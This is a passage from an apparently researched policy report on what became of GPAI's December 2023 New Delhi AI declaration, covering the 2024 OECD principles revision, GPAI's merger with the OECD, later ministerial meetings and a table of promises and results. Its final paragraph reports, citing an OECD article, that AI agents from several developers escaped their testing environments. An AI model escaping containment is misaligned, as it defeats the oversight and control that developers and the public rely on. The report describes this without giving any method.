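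Funding was another weakness. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI had relied on voluntary or minimal contributions, which led to frequent staff turnover. Most members also felt little ownership of the work, because centres in Canada and France organised nearly all of it. In New Delhi, the ministers promised GPAI a larger role and reaffirmed the part its expert centres would play, but they did not address its funding.

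Evidence from Antarctic governance suggests that non-binding agreements, or "soft law", do not automatically lead to binding ones, although their defenders often argue that governments can use them to test an arrangement before making it binding. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) examined the binding and non-binding instruments that governments have adopted for Antarctica. It found 19 direct links between different types of instrument adopted since 1995, and none of them turned a non-binding arrangement into a binding one. Seventeen were bulk retirements of old instruments. The binding rules did cite or act on 23 non-binding resolutions, so soft law may have had some indirect influence. AI policy may also develop differently, because Antarctica is governed by a long-established treaty system.

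There is better evidence that non-binding texts can spread ideas and vocabulary. Brookings traced the OECD AI Principles to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017. The Principles then became the basis for the G20's principles and for GPAI, and more than 50 countries have agreed to them. A small group of like-minded governments can move quickly and avoid the weak compromises that larger groups often need. Legislators can also borrow the language. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD.

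A law can also give a voluntary code legal weight by presuming that a company that follows the code meets a binding obligation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses this kind of presumption to decide whether certain voluntary codes count as part of a country's AI rules. The New Delhi declaration can't gain legal weight this way because it contains no instructions that a company can follow.

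These examples support the OECD Principles more than the declaration. Legislators could copy the OECD's definition because it was precise, whereas the ministers in New Delhi mostly restated existing principles and introduced little language that a law could use. The declaration's more distinctive contribution was to bring countries outside the OECD into the same political commitment and to promise that more would follow. This addressed a gap in participation. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that there are many international frameworks for AI but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. He also finds that governments still decide whether to carry out soft-law commitments, even when companies and civil society help shape them. A wider membership could therefore give more governments a say in GPAI's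 work, but each would still decide whether to act on it.

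## What became of the declaration, 2024 to 2026

Less than five months after the New Delhi meeting, the OECD revised the principles that GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed there.

### The May 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles

On 3 May 2024, ministers at the OECD's Council amended the Recommendation on AI for the second time in six months. They revised its principles, whereas the first amendment had changed only the definition of an AI system.

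In the revised text, the OECD made "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" part of respecting human rights and democratic values, as long as AI actors also respect freedom of expression. Safeguards such as human oversight now had to address "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", as well as uses that a system's makers did not intend. A new safety provision calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD also added labour and intellectual property rights to the risks that AI actors should manage throughout a system's life.

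The Principles now covered every concern that GPAI's ministers had listed in December 2023, including misinformation and intellectual property, which the earlier version had left out. The new coverage is general. Developers should manage risks to intellectual property, for example, but the Principles don't settle whether a developer needs a novelist's permission to train a chatbot on their books. The OECD went further than GPAI's ministers had on unsafe systems.

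No source shows that the New Delhi declaration caused the OECD to revise its Recommendation. The OECD attributed the revision to technological and policy developments, including generative AI, and to its five-year review of the Recommendation. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the changes, does not mention the GPAI declaration. Many governments belonged to both GPAI and the OECD and were reacting to the same technology, so the two bodies could easily have arrived at similar concerns separately.

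### The July 2024 declaration and the merger with the OECD

GPAI's ministers met again in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 and approved a longer list of risks. It begins with "safety and security and potential malicious uses", the most obvious omission from the 2023 list. The ministers also added harmful bias, the well-being of children, environmental sustainability, unfair competition and widening digital divides. They replaced "unemployment" with the more neutral "transforming the future of work". They did not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm.

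In the same text, the GPAI ministers noted their 2023 promise to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", then announced an integrated partnership with the OECD.

The decision came out of the failed talks on hosting GPAI's Secretariat. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 and offered two options, according to the GPAI Secretariat's concept note. GPAI could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The first option was closer to the promise of independence, but on 7 March GPAI's Executive Council chose the second. Officials approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement was due to expire two days after that deadline.

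The partnership brought together all the members of GPAI and the OECD, 44 countries in total, on an "equal footing", so countries outside the OECD have the same rights as OECD members in discussions and decisions. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new member or a declaration, whereas the old GPAI could act with a two-thirds majority. Officials do most of the work in a Plenary that meets at least twice a year. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals, and ministers give general direction in the Council.

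The plan also merged GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group with the OECD's own network of AI experts. The combined community now has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The experts' work can carry the GPAI and OECD logos only if the Plenary approves it. Experts can pursue other projects under an affiliated brand after governments have had three weeks to comment, but the partnership's budget does not pay for these. The experts could therefore still publish something like their 2023 proposal on detecting AI-generated content, but only with the governments' approval or outside funding.

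Cost was one reason for the merger. Each member of the old GPAI was contributing 54,000 euros to its Secretariat. Under the new arrangement, the OECD's core budget covers most of the cost, and members outside the OECD pay 20,000 euros a year. The OECD (2024) also argued that the partnership would connect research with policymaking and pool the two bodies' experts.

Brookings supported the merger. It expected GPAI's work to feed directly into OECD policy recommendations, and thought the OECD's budget would give GPAI the stability it had lacked. It criticized the old GPAI and did not discuss the promise of independence.

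The most obvious objection to the merger rests on that promise. The partnership follows OECD rules and its budget is ultimately part of the OECD's, yet members such as India and Brazil do not belong to the OECD. But the old GPAI already had its Secretariat there, and Canada and France had organised most of its work. The ministers abandoned their promise, but most governments probably gained more influence over GPAI's projects than they lost.

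### Belgrade and the meeting planned for Bratislava

The integrated partnership held its first ministerial meeting in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In the Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024) replaced the 2023 list of risks with topics for analysis and for developing good practice. The topics include employment, data protection and privacy, intellectual property, environmental impacts, sustainable agriculture, biotechnology and global inequalities in access to AI. "Risk identification and mitigation" is one of the topics. The declaration does not mention malicious use or misinformation, which was the first concern on the 2023 list.

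The reason for these omissions is unclear. GPAI's summary of the meeting (2025) records no discussion of misinformation, but it does show how the need for consensus could limit the text. Someone suggested referring to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed in July. The ministers left it out because the larger membership was "not fully aligned" on including it. All the delegations supported the final wording, but one needed more time to get approval at home, which delayed the formal adoption.

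The ministers also committed to meeting again in Bratislava in 2025. They had an earlier chance to talk in Paris on 9 February, just before France's AI Action Summit. The Serbian government's *Djuric on visit to France* announced a GPAI ministerial meeting there, and Radio Slovakia International's *Slovak President to attend AI summit in Paris* described the meeting as informal.

Plans for the Bratislava meeting were well advanced by May. The Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025) includes a note from Slovakia that gives the dates as 25 and 26 November. Ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" and discuss computing power, investment, agriculture and jobs. The programme also included a presentation on a GPAI project on generative AI safety.

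The ministerial meeting almost certainly did not take place. Bratislava hosted a large AI event from 24 to 26 November, but Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised it, according to Radio Slovakia International's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes three events at the forum: a high-level AI summit, a meeting of ministers on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. None was a meeting of GPAI's Council. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) records that GPAI's officials and experts had met in Paris earlier that month. The OECD's list of GPAI declarations has no entry for 2025. The reason the plan changed is unclear.

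### New Delhi in February 2026

GPAI's ministers next met formally on 20 February 2026, again in New Delhi, alongside the AI Impact Summit. Singapore and South Korea chaired the meeting and issued a summary of the discussion, which, unlike a declaration, does not commit ministers to an agreed text. The plan in the 2024 concept note had been for a statement or declaration every year.

In the summary, GPAI (2026) credited the July 2024 summit with creating a successful partnership and described the Belgrade declaration as a guide for its work. The summary did not mention the December 2023 declaration or list any risks of AI. The ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members.

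The AI Impact Summit declaration, which a much larger group of governments endorsed that week, is vaguer about risk than any of GPAI's three declarations since 2023. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text, which lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of technical solutions, suitable policies and industry-led voluntary measures. The declaration does not use the word "risk" or mention misinformation, privacy, intellectual property or threats to democracy. It does address jobs, but through retraining, and it acknowledges AI's growing demand for energy. The endorsers included the United States, China, Russia and Iran, which probably made it harder to agree on a list of specific dangers.

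### The promises of December 2023 and their results

The table compares the main promises in the GPAI declaration of December 2023 with the record up to late 2026.

| Promise | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support India's plan for access to computing and data | Unknown | Research and measurement, but no reported sharing scheme |
| Make sustainable agriculture a priority | Partly done | Still on the work programme in 2026 |
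| Pursue a more diverse membership | Partly done | 18 more countries, few of them low or middle-income |
| Address generative AI through applied projects | Partly done | A reporting framework for companies and research on AI agents |
| Help develop skills and governance, including in poorer countries | Partly done | An online policy toolkit |
| Strengthen GPAI's independent identity | Dropped | The merger with the OECD |
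| Adopt relevant GPAI projects | Unknown | No body assigned to track adoption |

Neither GPAI's later declarations nor its 2026 summary reports that members shared computers or datasets. In Belgrade, ministers promised to study ways of reducing inequalities in infrastructure, data and resources. By 2026, one of GPAI's priorities was to publish live data on computing capacity. This data could show officials in Senegal how far their country lags behind others, but it would not give its researchers more computing power.

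India kept pursuing the idea outside GPAI. At the AI Impact Summit, governments took note of a voluntary charter to promote access to basic AI resources. India may also have supported smaller projects while it chaired GPAI in 2024, so the promise was not clearly dropped.

The promise on sustainable agriculture survived the merger. The topic appears in the Belgrade declaration and was on the programme for Bratislava. In February 2026, ministers again named it as a subject for future work, as a study of AI's "transformative impact" on farming and other sectors. GPAI's declarations and the 2026 summary do not report any of the practical farming applications that ministers hoped for in 2023.

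GPAI's membership grew from 28 countries and the EU in December 2023 to 46 countries and the EU in 2026. Most of the growth came from the merger, which brought in 16 OECD members at once. Only a few of these, such as Colombia, were middle-income countries. The other two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are high-income. The ministers therefore achieved a much larger membership but made little progress on their "particular focus on low and middle-income countries".

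The conditions for joining may be part of the reason. The annual fee is lower than the old contribution, but new members must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, not just endorse GPAI's copy of its principles. Applicants must also show that they actively promote responsible AI and can nominate qualified experts, and every existing member has to agree to admit them.

GPAI has offered some help to countries outside the partnership. In February 2026, ministers backed an AI policy toolkit that GPAI would develop with non-members. By November, the OECD's AI website offered a toolkit for governments to map their policies, identify priorities and look at examples from elsewhere. This partly fulfils the promise on skills and governance, although the toolkit's existence does not show how many governments have used it.

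The most substantial result on generative and advanced AI is a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, which is only partly attributable to GPAI. The OECD built the framework at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025, and GPAI's ministers listed improving it among their priorities a year later.

Each participating organisation publishes a report on how it identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and helps people recognise AI-generated content, among other subjects. Reporting on AI-generated content keeps one of the ministers' 2023 concerns within GPAI's work: misinformation, which the Belgrade declaration does not mention. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations published 25 reports in 2025.

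The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework in late May 2026 to make reporting simpler and cover newer developments such as AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can, for example, count how many organisations report testing their systems in a certain way and then see how each one does it. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. The number of participating developers of the most advanced AI may not have risen, because the OECD also designed the new version to attract smaller firms and other businesses in the AI supply chain. The framework is voluntary, so a company with weak safeguards can choose not to report.

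GPAI also took up agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. At the Paris meeting in November 2025, the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center presented plans to collect examples of its practical use, and participants asked for a wider range of countries and subjects. In September 2026, the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations*, which draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and govern such systems. This work responds to the rapid progress that ministers had noted in 2023, but it is research on current practice rather than the kind of applied project they had promised.

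By late 2026, AI agents had also created a problem that the 2023 declaration did not anticipate. On 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé noted in an OECD article, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, that agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped from their testing environments. The article gives their own views, not the OECD's. They argued that governments cannot reliably estimate the likelihood of many emerging AI risks, and that waiting for conclusive evidence could mean acting too late to prevent harm. They recommended reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping policies adaptable as knowledge improves.
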